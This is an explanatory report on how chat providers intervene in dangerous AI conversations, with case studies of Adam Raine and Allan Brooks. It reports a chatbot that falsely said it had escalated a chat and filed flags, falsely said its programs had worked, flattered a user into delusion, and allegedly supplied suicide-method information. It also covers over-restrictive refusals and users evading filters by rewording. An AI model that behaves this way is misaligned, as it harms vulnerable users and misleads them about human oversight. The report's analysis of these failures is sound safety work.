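# Choosing between refusal, reset, suspension and retraining when an AI conversation turns dangerous

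## Four places to intervene: the reply, the conversation, the account and the model

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude let people exchange messages with a language model, a program that has learned how to write replies by training on very large amounts of text. A small share of these conversations turn dangerous, as when a user talks about suicide or hurting somebody, or sinks further into a false belief that the chatbot keeps confirming. The provider, the company that runs the service, then has to decide whether to change the single reply, close or restart the conversation, restrict the person's account, or alter the model that answers everybody. These remedies differ in how fast they work, how many people they reach, and what damage they do when the provider has misread the situation.

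### How a chat service is layered

The smallest unit is the turn, which consists of one user message and the model's reply. The model bases that reply only on what it learned during training and on a body of text called the context. The context normally contains the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the user's new message.

A session is one conversation thread. Before each reply, the model reads the earlier messages in the thread, including its own. If the model agreed with a strange claim ten turns ago, that agreement is still in the context and still influences its next reply. A long session can therefore drift without any single turn looking like the mistake. Starting a new session, called a reset, removes the earlier conversation from the context, so it no longer influences the model's replies.

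An account links a person's sessions. Some services also save notes about the user and add them to the context of later sessions. Without such notes, the model starts each session with no information about earlier ones, even though the provider may still have them stored in full. A warning sign can therefore be in the provider's records but missing from what the model can read.

All accounts share the same underlying model. A provider may run several models and may pass a message from one to another, which is called routing, but no user has a private copy. Any change to a model therefore affects everyone who uses it.

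### What the provider can do at each level

Much of the intervention at the level of the reply comes from the model's training. The model can decline all or part of a request (a refusal) or steer the user towards a safer subject, a helpline or another person (a redirection). It can also give a safe completion, which helps as far as is safe and leaves out the harmful part. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI presents safe completion as the basis for its handling of high-risk conversations.

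Providers also place automated checks around the model, such as classifiers, which Anthropic defines as small AI models that scan active conversations. One classifier on Claude's website looks for signs of suicidal thinking and displays a banner with crisis services. Anthropic has it also flag fiction about suicide and people asking how to help someone else. Such a broad trigger is reasonable for a banner, which only briefly irritates a novelist, but it would be a terrible one for closing an account.

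Classifiers can also intervene more forcefully, without human review. Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation to change how Claude treats the next message and, in a narrow set of cases, can stop Claude from responding. OpenAI warns the user or blocks the reply when its tools detect a problem.

A conversation can be reset or ended. The user resets it by opening a new chat, which the provider can also suggest or force. The model or the provider ends it by closing the session so that the user can add nothing more. Claude itself decides whether to end a chat, and Anthropic tells it to do so only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed, or when the user asks. The user's other chats stay open, and the user can start a new one at once. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats automatically when someone seems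 fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that several such endings may lead OpenAI to pause the account for a time, which affects all of the user's chats.

Account measures range from mild to severe. OpenAI lists warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, all of which users can appeal. This report calls a temporary loss of access a suspension and a permanent one a ban. According to *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI considers the severity of the violation and whether the user has broken the rules before when choosing a penalty. Some account measures let users keep their access. OpenAI automatically places users its system estimates to be under 18 in a version with stronger protections, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Adults placed there by mistake can confirm their age.

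According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then review the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. Staff can dismiss the flag, pass the case up for closer investigation or act on it. If they ban someone, OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones.

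The provider can also contact someone outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an adult user can name a friend or relative in advance. If the user later talks about self-harm in a worrying way, ChatGPT tells them that an alert may follow, and a small team reviews the situation. If the team shares the concern, the contact receives a short message without any of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. The most serious step is a referral, a report about the user to the police, which OpenAI reserves for an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin.

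Bans are far more common than that. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The total is a poor measure of dangerous conversations, because Anthropic also bans people for reasons such as signing up from an unsupported country. The figures do show that bans can be reversed, and that this depends almost entirely on the user asking. Users appealed about 3 or 4 of every 100 bans, and roughly a tenth of those appeals succeeded.

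Intervening on the model has the widest reach because it affects every user. The provider can train the model further (retraining) or replace a released model with its earlier version (a rollback). OpenAI has used training to improve how its model answers users who show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Retraining takes time because the provider has to prepare examples, then train, test and release the model. A rollback can be faster because the older version already exists, but it also brings back that version's flaws.

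| Level | What the provider can do | Who decides | Speed | Whom it touches | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Refuse, redirect, give a safe completion, show a helpline, block the reply, route the message | The model or a classifier | Seconds | One user, for one turn | The user writes again |
| Conversation | Reset the session or end the chat | The model or an automated system; users can reset for themselves | Seconds | One user, in one thread | The user opens a new session |
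| Account | Warn, move to a protected version, alert a contact, suspend, ban, refer to the police | Automated systems flag; human reviewers judge the serious cases | Immediate for some automated steps, an hour or much longer with human review | One person in every session, and sometimes family or police | Appeal, or the end of the suspension; nobody can recall a police report |
| Model | Retrain, roll back, withdraw | Company staff | Slowest, though a rollback is quicker than retraining | Everyone who uses the model | The provider can reverse the change; a single user cannot |

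### Three sources of danger

Which row of the table to use depends on where the danger comes from as well as how severe it is, so two equally alarming conversations can call for opposite treatment.

Suspending a user who is at risk of self-harm penalises the person the provider wants to protect. It does not remove the danger, and it takes away a place where the user was talking and might have seen a helpline number. These are reasons to prefer careful replies and, in serious cases, to bring in another person. Anthropic therefore directs Claude not to end a chat when the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves.

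When a user may harm others, the person in danger is usually outside the conversation and unaware of it. A kind reply may calm the user, but the provider cannot rely on that. Refusal withholds information and a ban withdraws the tool, but the user may still intend harm after both. That is why referrals exist and why human reviewers get involved early in these cases. Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT steers users who want to hurt themselves towards help, while OpenAI sends plans to hurt somebody else to a reviewer who can call the police. Such plans are hard to judge because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a user may never mention the target, the means or the timing.

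Providers disagree on whether to keep a potentially violent user talking. Anthropic's instruction against ending chats applies when the user or other people are in imminent danger, while OpenAI's new feature closes chats that show signs of violent fixation. These rules have different triggers, so they do not directly contradict each other. But Anthropic's keeps the conversation open as a chance to calm the user, whereas OpenAI's closes it as something contributing to the danger.

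The model can also be the source of the danger, when it feeds a user's delusion or distress by agreeing, flattering or elaborating. The user has broken no rule, so a warning or suspension would punish someone the product misled. The fault lies in the context, the model's training, or both. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over long exchanges, Gizmodo reported, so a reset is sensible to try. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and a classifier built to find suicidal or violent language may miss a conversation that looks like an unusually enthusiastic collaboration. Retraining changes the model for all users, including those nobody flagged.

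The sources of danger can overlap. A person with a delusion of being persecuted may become dangerous to whoever they believe is persecuting them, and the provider then has reason to act on both the model's replies and the account.

### An invented example: Monday and Tuesday

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot on Monday evening that she is exhausted and sees no future for herself. The model answers gently and gives her a helpline number. On Tuesday she opens a new chat and asks how to find a good home for her cat.

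Thousands of people ask that for ordinary reasons, such as a move, an allergy or a new baby. After Monday, it might mean that she is putting her affairs in order or that she has an allergy.

At the level of the reply, a model that has only Tuesday's session answers the question about a cat. It has no reason to refuse, because the information is harmless whoever receives it. A model that also had the context from Monday could answer and ask how she is doing.

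Intervening in the conversation by closing or resetting Tuesday's chat would achieve nothing. She already reset it herself by opening a new chat. A reset might free another user from a spiralling delusion, but hers hid the warning, which was the one fact that mattered.

Only the account links the two days. OpenAI built what it calls safety summaries to carry earlier warning signs into later conversations. A specially trained model writes these short factual notes, and the system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. With such a note in the context, the model could give the better reply. Reviewers might also alert a trusted contact, if she had named one. Suspending her account would also be possible, but it would be cruel. As of May 2026 the summaries covered self-harm and harm to others, so a delusion that grows over a week of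 separate chats fell outside their stated scope.

At the level of the model, the provider can train future versions to respond better to despair or to make better use of notes about earlier chats. This may help a great many people later, but it does nothing for an individual user who is in despair now.

### Three tests for a remedy

The following chapters apply the same tests to each remedy, including proportionality, the principle that a measure should be no more intrusive than its purpose requires. For the woman with the cat, a suspension would fail this test, while a gentle question would not. The principle applies to detection as well as punishment, because a provider cannot connect Monday's conversation with Tuesday's without keeping or scanning something from Monday. Anthropic requires 30 days of data storage for some of its most capable models to catch attacks spread over several requests,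 according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, and it conceded that customers used to having nothing stored would dislike this. The purpose there is computer security, but a provider looking for signs of despair would intrude in the same way, by storing private conversations, nearly all of them innocent.

The next test is harm to vulnerable users. A remedy can hurt someone whom the provider has correctly identified as in distress, for example by cutting them off in the middle of a crisis. It can also hurt a harmless user whom the system wrongly flagged as dangerous (a false positive). Detection errors determine how often this happens, but the severity of the harm depends on the level at which the provider intervenes. A user will soon forget an unneeded banner, but a wrongful ban can make them lose years of saved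 work, and a wrongful referral can bring police to their door.

The remaining test is evasion, or how easily a user can get around the measure. A user can ask again after a refusal, and can open another chat after one is ended, which Anthropic allows by design. A banned user can try to register under a different name. In all three cases the user persists within the same service, and the last two are also displacement, a user's move to another chat, account or service after a restriction. Retraining is harder to evade within the service because every new chat and account uses the same model, but it doesn't affect a user who leaves for a competitor.

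## Adam Raine and ChatGPT: refusing and redirecting within a reply

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had used ChatGPT since September 2024, at first for homework and later to talk about wanting to die. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Both sides agree that ChatGPT pointed him towards help, but the family says no stronger intervention followed. The case is therefore a hard test of how much a provider can achieve through single replies.

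### What the family alleges

The parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, filed their *First Amended Complaint* on 22 October 2025. It gives only the parents' side, which OpenAI disputes, but it quotes long passages of the chats. Those quotations are more reliable than the motives the lawyers infer from them.

Adam first asked ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry and university admissions. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness, and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died. In December he wrote that it calmed him to know he could kill himself if things went badly wrong. ChatGPT answered that he was not alone and that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". In the passage the lawyers quote, ChatGPT did not suggest that he talk to anybody.

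From then on, the family alleges, ChatGPT typically responded to Adam's questions about suicide methods with information, sometimes added crisis resources, and continued when he asked for more. In March 2025 he wrote several times that he was about to act. Each time, ChatGPT gently suggested he reach out for help, then continued the conversation. Once, it resisted a question and offered crisis resources, then answered the question one turn later. Adam told it about four suicide attempts within two weeks. After the second, according to the family, ChatGPT neither closed the session nor started any emergency procedure.

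Some of the quoted replies were worse than a failure to act, because a redirection is supposed to steer a user towards another person and these steered Adam away from the people he lived with. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that somebody would stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. It also told him that it was wise, for now, to avoid opening up to his mother.

The family also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software detected the danger. The software estimates the probability that each message or image contains self-harm, violence or other problem content. Edelson PC counts 377 of Adam's messages that the software flagged for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16. Yet the last photograph he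 sent, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. The software scored it without taking into account the preceding weeks, which would have made its meaning hard for a reader to miss.

The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations because ChatGPT already stops people who ask for copyrighted text or forbidden images. But their examples are refusals, and in one of them ChatGPT goes on to offer help with something else, so the user can continue. It is damning if ChatGPT was firmer about the text of a book than about suicide, but the comparison shows only that OpenAI could train a firm refusal, not that it had a working way to end a chat in early 2025.

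### Did OpenAI's written rules cause it?

Much of the complaint concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Guidelines from July 2022 listed self-harm among the content that ChatGPT should refuse. In the first Model Spec, published on 8 May 2024, OpenAI told the model to give people space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The family argues that OpenAI gave up a clear rule to keep people talking.

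The documents support part of this. OpenAI did tell the model to stay in the conversation, and an instruction to stay and listen without ever making things worse is harder to follow than one to decline. But the lawyers read the 2022 rule as forbidding any discussion of suicide, while the text they reproduce covers only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, which does not include a teenager writing that he feels hopeless.

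OpenAI also gives a different chronology. It published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the parents first sued. There it dates the training of its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language to early 2023, more than a year before the rule the family blames.

The February 2025 rules still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the replies are quoted accurately, ChatGPT broke those rules, so stricter rules would have protected Adam only if ChatGPT had followed them more closely.

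### The remedies the family wants

The family wants a court order requiring OpenAI to end self-harm chats automatically, refuse to discuss suicide methods in a way users cannot get around, and tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. The order would also require age verification, parental consent, warnings about psychological dependency and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. The family also asks for damages, the return of Adam's subscription fees, and the deletion of models built from minors' conversations that OpenAI obtained without proper safeguards.

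Edelson PC words its request about ending chats in two ways. One passage asks for automatic termination "for self-harm content", which could close the chat on somebody who mentions having hurt themselves years ago. The formal list at the end asks for termination when "self-harm or suicide methods are discussed", which a court could limit to questions about how to carry out either act. Under that narrower reading, a person who wants to talk about despair would keep the conversation, which the first wording might end.

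### What OpenAI answered, and where the case stands

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it. OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Decoder reported that OpenAI also argued that Adam broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past the safety filters. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded by accusing the company of releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, despite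 concerns about flattery and safety.

The family and OpenAI agree that ChatGPT gave Adam Raine crisis resources. The family calls them perfunctory and says they gave a false impression of safety, while OpenAI counts them as evidence of care. If ChatGPT did redirect him at least 100 times, that is also evidence that redirection was not working. A provider has reason to try something else well before the hundredth attempt.

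The argument about disguised intentions has a similar problem. It may matter to a court that has to divide responsibility, but for a provider choosing a remedy, it means that a 16-year-old could evade the safeguard just by writing another message in the same session.

No trial has tested these claims. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the Raine case with eleven others against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them together (*Order Re*, 2026). The Raines opposed this and OpenAI supported it. Murphy also paused the cases until a coordination judge took over.

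The group had grown to about two dozen lawsuits by July, and lawyers expected at least 50, with litigation that could last for years, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). On 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* courtroom.

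### How a refusal works

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with replies that decline them, then rewarding it for declining similar requests. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency rather than a separate on/off control, so the same model can decline a request and then grant it when the user rewords it.

Classifiers separate from the model block unsafe replies, and they are stricter for minors and people who are not logged in. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers had failed to block some content, usually because they underestimated how serious it was.

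The older style of refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests that look harmful. The model has to infer the user's intent, which the user can easily misstate. The model may also refuse legitimate requests. For example, it may turn away a mother who has found worrying messages on her daughter's phone because she uses the same words as someone in danger.

### How a redirection works

When a user writes that they want to hurt themselves, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to decline any request for instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them towards help. ChatGPT gives the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an international directory elsewhere. OpenAI describes this as part of the model's behaviour, unlike the banner on Claude's website, which a separate classifier switches on. The model therefore has to produce the redirection afresh in each reply,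 and OpenAI warns that this can fail in a long chat, as the case of Allan Brooks illustrates.

Edelson PC cites an open letter from a group of clinicians, published in September 2025, that recommends a blunt redirection. As soon as a user expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT would say that it is not human and cannot give the support they need, and would tell them to contact someone they trust or call 988. This would make clear what the chatbot is, but it may also end the only conversation the person was willing to have.

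In August 2025, OpenAI described few measures beyond the reply itself for a user in Adam's position. It said human review was for users planning to harm others. For self-harm, it described supportive replies, blocked outputs and helpline details, and it did not refer cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. That limit is defensible, but there are many steps between giving a helpline number and calling the police, and OpenAI was then only exploring them. A week later, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would notify parents who had linked their account to a teenager's if the system detected that the teenager was in acute distress.

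### How a safe completion works

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes safe completion, a training method that bases rewards on a judgement about the model's reply instead of a yes-or-no decision about the user's request.

The model is first trained on example replies in which it reasons through OpenAI's written safety policy, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, receives a score for each and adjusts towards what scores well. The score penalises an unsafe reply in proportion to how severe the harm would be, so a reply with slightly too much detail is penalised less than a full set of instructions. It also rewards replies that help the user, either directly by doing what the user asked or indirectly, such as by explaining why the model is holding back and offering a safer alternative.

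Suppose somebody asks how burglars defeat a certain kind of lock. A model trained only to refuse has to judge whether the user is a homeowner or a burglar. A model trained for safe completion can explain which locks are weak and what to buy instead, but leave out the technique. Because that reply helps a homeowner and is little use to a burglar, the model doesn't have to determine which one the user is.

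The researchers compared safe-completion training with refusal training in controlled experiments. They also compared GPT-5, which uses safe-completion training, with the earlier model o3, which does not. Safe-completion training made models safer on dual-use requests, which could serve harmless or harmful ends. The remaining failures were less severe, and the models were substantially more helpful. Human and automated evaluators both preferred them. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, because those two models differ in many other ways. Both comparisons measured the quality of replies, not what distressed people did after reading them.

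For a case like Adam's, the training's most useful property is that a user should not be able to get the content by offering a new explanation. If instructions for suicide are unsafe whoever receives them, the user's reason makes no difference. The training should therefore reduce failures like the alleged exchange in which ChatGPT resisted and then answered a turn later. It does less about the other quoted replies. A reply that romanticises death or discourages a boy from talking to his mother may contain no instructions, and the training helps there only if the people who write the policy and the scoring have thought of that harm.

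Other researchers want to keep the refusal and improve the rest of the reply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. This seems the sounder approach when someone asks about suicide methods. The model should refuse outright to provide the method, but the rest of its reply should still be useful.

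### How routing works, and why users objected

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router that chooses between a fast chat model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that the router would also pass a conversation to a reasoning model when the system detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had selected. In its tests, OpenAI had found that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

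The change caused an outcry by the end of that month. People who had chosen GPT-4o, many of them paying subscribers, complained that ChatGPT was switching them to another model mid-chat without asking. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged the "strong reactions" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that routing happened message by message, that the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

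That last point only partly addresses the complaint, since a user who suspects nothing has no reason to ask. It would be more honest for OpenAI to announce each switch as it happens. But people in distress would then learn that the system has classified them as fragile, and some would stop confiding in it. Neither choice is obviously right, though a clear general explanation in the settings would have little downside.

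In October 2025, in a post that Edelson PC reproduces, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. These false positives annoyed a great many people, but none of them lost an account or had contact with the police as a result.

Routing also doesn't clear the conversation's history. The reasoning model receives the same context as the model it replaces, including weeks of replies that may have been too agreeable. It may assess that history better, but the default model takes over again when the next message looks harmless.

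### How people in distress receive these replies

In *"It happened to be the perfect thing"* (2024), Siddals, Torous and Coxon interviewed 19 people who had used AI chatbots for their mental health. Many described the chatbot as an emotional sanctuary, and some said that its safety guardrails disrupted this. A message telling them to seek help elsewhere could feel like rejection when they were most vulnerable. The interviews show that a reply written to be safe can hurt, but not how common this is, because the sample was small, the participants chose to take part, and most of them were fond of the chatbots.

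*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), by Ajmani and colleagues, helps to explain why. The researchers collected accounts from 53 people who had turned to conversational AI in a mental health crisis, often because they could not reach a professional or were afraid of burdening somebody. Giving them a phone number does not ease that fear. But the 16 mental health experts the researchers also interviewed considered human contact essential in a crisis, so the chatbot should still direct people to human help and must also prepare them for that contact.

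Tests have found chatbots reliable on the highest-risk and lowest-risk questions about suicide but inconsistent on those in between. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked 13 clinical experts to sort 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies. None of the three directly answered a question at the highest level, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate levels. Each question was asked with no conversation before it, which is the easiest setting for a safeguard.

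Specialised products did worse in a test by Pichowicz and colleagues (2025), who sent messages showing increasing suicidal risk to 29 chatbot agents, many of them sold for mental health support. The researchers rated about 52% of the agents marginal, 48% inadequate and none adequate. The agents often failed to give the right emergency number. Models have improved since both studies, so the figures are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how today's products perform.

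The best evidence that the form of a redirection matters predates current chatbots. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomised trial on Koko, an online peer-support service. Software identified users who seemed to be in crisis, and some of them received a short automated exchange that asked what might keep them from using a crisis service. It then responded to the obstacle they named, such as a worry about what would happen on the call. These users were 23% more likely than the control group to report using a crisis service. That is a relative, self-reported increase, and the trial was not designed to show whether fewer of them harmed themselves. Still, the intervention took a few messages and no staff, and a modern chatbot could hold the same exchange far more naturally.

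The result bears directly on OpenAI's defence. According to OpenAI, Adam had written that he had already reached out to people he trusted. Someone in that position knows that help exists and has concluded that it does not work for him. Repeating the advice to seek help is unlikely to change his mind, but asking what happened when he tried might.

### Why a provider might stop at the reply

The main advantage of refusing and redirecting within a reply is that the person stays in contact, and can still change their mind or mention someone who could help, such as a sister who lives nearby. Closing the chat may also confirm many suicidal people's belief that they are too much for anyone to deal with.

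Needless helpline messages also do little harm, so a provider can accept thousands of them to catch one emergency. Responding within the conversation is also more proportionate, because the provider doesn't have to keep a file on the user, let a stranger read private conversations or call the family.

Any harm from stronger measures would fall mostly on the people the provider wants to help. Many adults talk about suicidal thoughts for years without being in immediate danger. If every mention set off an alert or closed the chat, they would soon learn not to bring up these thoughts.

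### Why the reply is not enough

All of this assumes that the replies are good. Keeping somebody in contact with a careful listener is a benefit, but the complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave Raine information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. If that is accurate, continuing the conversation made things worse, and the instruction never to quit it prolonged the harm.

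Refusing or redirecting within a reply does little harm if the emergency turns out to be a false alarm. But missing a real emergency is as harmful as it would be at any other level of intervention, and a provider with no other remedy has no other way to catch it.

Even when the model has the earlier warning signs in its context, it can't escalate within a reply, so the hundredth redirection is the same kind of act as the first. By the family's count, the software flagged 23 of Adam Raine's messages with more than 90% confidence, and none of those flags led to human involvement. A trained reviewer could have read the 23 messages in a few minutes. Doing the same for everyone who uses ChatGPT is a much larger job, and its size depends on the base rate and how often the flags are wrong.

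Providers can also miss the problem if they test replies one at a time. Edelson PC cites figures from OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5, in which the older GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in what appears to have been a single-prompt test, and 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The questions in the two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. But the perfect score on isolated questions was a poor guide to how the model would behave with a teenager who used it for nearly four hours a day.

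Reply-level remedies should still come first in almost every conversation about self-harm. The weakness in Adam's case was that there was no second step. A provider could refuse information about methods every time, go on talking about everything else, and count warning signs across sessions so that a person reviews the case when they accumulate. That would keep the contact that OpenAI values and provide some of the escalation that the family asks for.

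### What California requires

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, requires this redirection for companion chatbots. The law defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over a continuing relationship. The definition excludes bots that serve only purposes such as customer service, but it arguably covers a general assistant like ChatGPT.

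An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line, when they express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. From July 2027, it must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes how many of these referrals it issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

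The law does not require an operator to end a chat, alert a parent or have a person review the case, no matter how often a user expresses suicidal thoughts. If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT met the current referral requirement more than 100 times in its chats with Adam. The duty to prevent harmful content would have been harder to meet. The annual reports will show little about that duty because they count the referrals operators send, not what users do afterward.

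## Allan Brooks and ChatGPT: starting again in a new conversation

Over 21 days and about 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, had no history of mental illness. He stopped believing this in late May 2025, after he described the discovery to a different chatbot that had none of the earlier conversation in its context. Unlike in Adam Raine's case, where the provider had to respond to a user's despair, the danger here came mostly from the model's own replies, so the obvious remedy is a reset.

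### Three weeks with "Lawrence"

DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reconstructs the case from a transcript of more than 3,000 pages. On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. When the conversation moved on to physics, he remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point where the replies changed from straightforward and accurate to flattering.

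Eight hours after his first question, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional, and it answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all and got reassurance every time.

On the fifth day Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence. ChatGPT wrote programs that were supposed to test the new mathematics by breaking standard encryption, and when they made little progress, it falsely told him they had worked. A real break would have put the world's computer security at risk, so Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency and telephoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security to warn them. Almost nobody replied, and ChatGPT told him this showed how serious his findings were. By then he was skipping meals and sleeping little.

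Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Whichever of them was right, an AI provider can see that a man who has stopped eating and is calling security agencies needs a different kind of reply.

Brooks finally described to Google's Gemini, which he used at work, what he and ChatGPT had built and what it could supposedly do. Gemini replied that the chance that this was true was "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He took that answer back to ChatGPT, which admitted after a long exchange that the claims were false.

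### Was Gemini better, or just new to the conversation?

The New York Times tested this by giving excerpts of the transcript to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asking each to write the next reply. Both answered much as ChatGPT had, no matter where in the conversation they started. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

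So Gemini probably helped because it had no history with Brooks. The test was small and informal, and he had also asked Gemini a different kind of question, with the whole improbable story in a single message. But it is hard to explain the result by Gemini being a more sensible chatbot.

The excerpts contained fewer than 20 messages each, so a model can start flattering a user without a million words of earlier flattery in its context. A user who opens a new chat and pastes in a page or two of the old one may run into the same problem again.

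### What Steven Adler found in the transcript

Steven Adler worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety research. With Brooks's permission, he studied the full transcript and published an analysis in October 2025. He ran the transcript through OpenAI's publicly released classifiers, developed with MIT. The classifiers score a chatbot's messages for habits that can reinforce a delusion. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness", according to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

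These percentages would be easier to interpret alongside scores for ordinary chats, since a chatbot also agrees a lot when helping with a recipe. They still show that OpenAI could have detected the problem with tools it already had. The classifiers analyze what the model writes, so they can catch a dangerous conversation even if the user never mentions death or violence.

Adler also found that ChatGPT had made false claims about getting help. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that once Brooks realised the discovery was false, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself. ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation immediately, and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags". It could not trigger a human review or detect whether an automated system had flagged the chat. Adler knew this from his years at OpenAI, but the claims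 were so convincing that he asked the company whether something had changed, and it confirmed that nothing had.

Such a false promise can itself do harm, because a user who thinks the report has been submitted may stop looking for a person to tell. Brooks kept trying, but OpenAI's support service sent him mostly generic replies, including advice on changing the name that ChatGPT used for him. Eventually he received a reply, apparently from a human, that acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards".

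In *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, Wilkins reports that Adler advised AI companies to stop their chatbots from misleading users about what the chatbots can do, and to staff support teams with people trained for cases like this one. He also advised them to use the safety classifiers they already have, and to nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones. The classifiers should help determine when a nudge appears, since a run of several hundred fawning replies is a good reason to interrupt. A nudge after a fixed number of hours will reach many people who are using the chatbot without any problem, such as to write a novel.

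### Why long sessions go wrong

After a chatbot has called an idea revolutionary in 200 replies, sudden doubt would break the pattern of the conversation. Toner compares chatbots to improvisational actors, who build on whatever the scene has established. OpenAI's training had also made ChatGPT prone to flattery that spring, but the model's earlier agreement can keep a delusion going even after whatever started it has stopped.

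*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) offers statistical evidence for this by modeling how one message that endorses a delusion changes the odds that later messages will do the same. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages had the strongest and longest-lasting influence on its own later ones. Users tended to cause sharper immediate shifts, while chatbots sustained the belief over longer stretches.

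In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that parts of a model's safety training may also degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, a user who mentions suicide gets a hotline number at first, but many messages later gets an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI also described a user who says he is invincible after two nights without sleep. ChatGPT might miss the danger or treat the claim as play, and subtly reinforce it by exploring it with curiosity.

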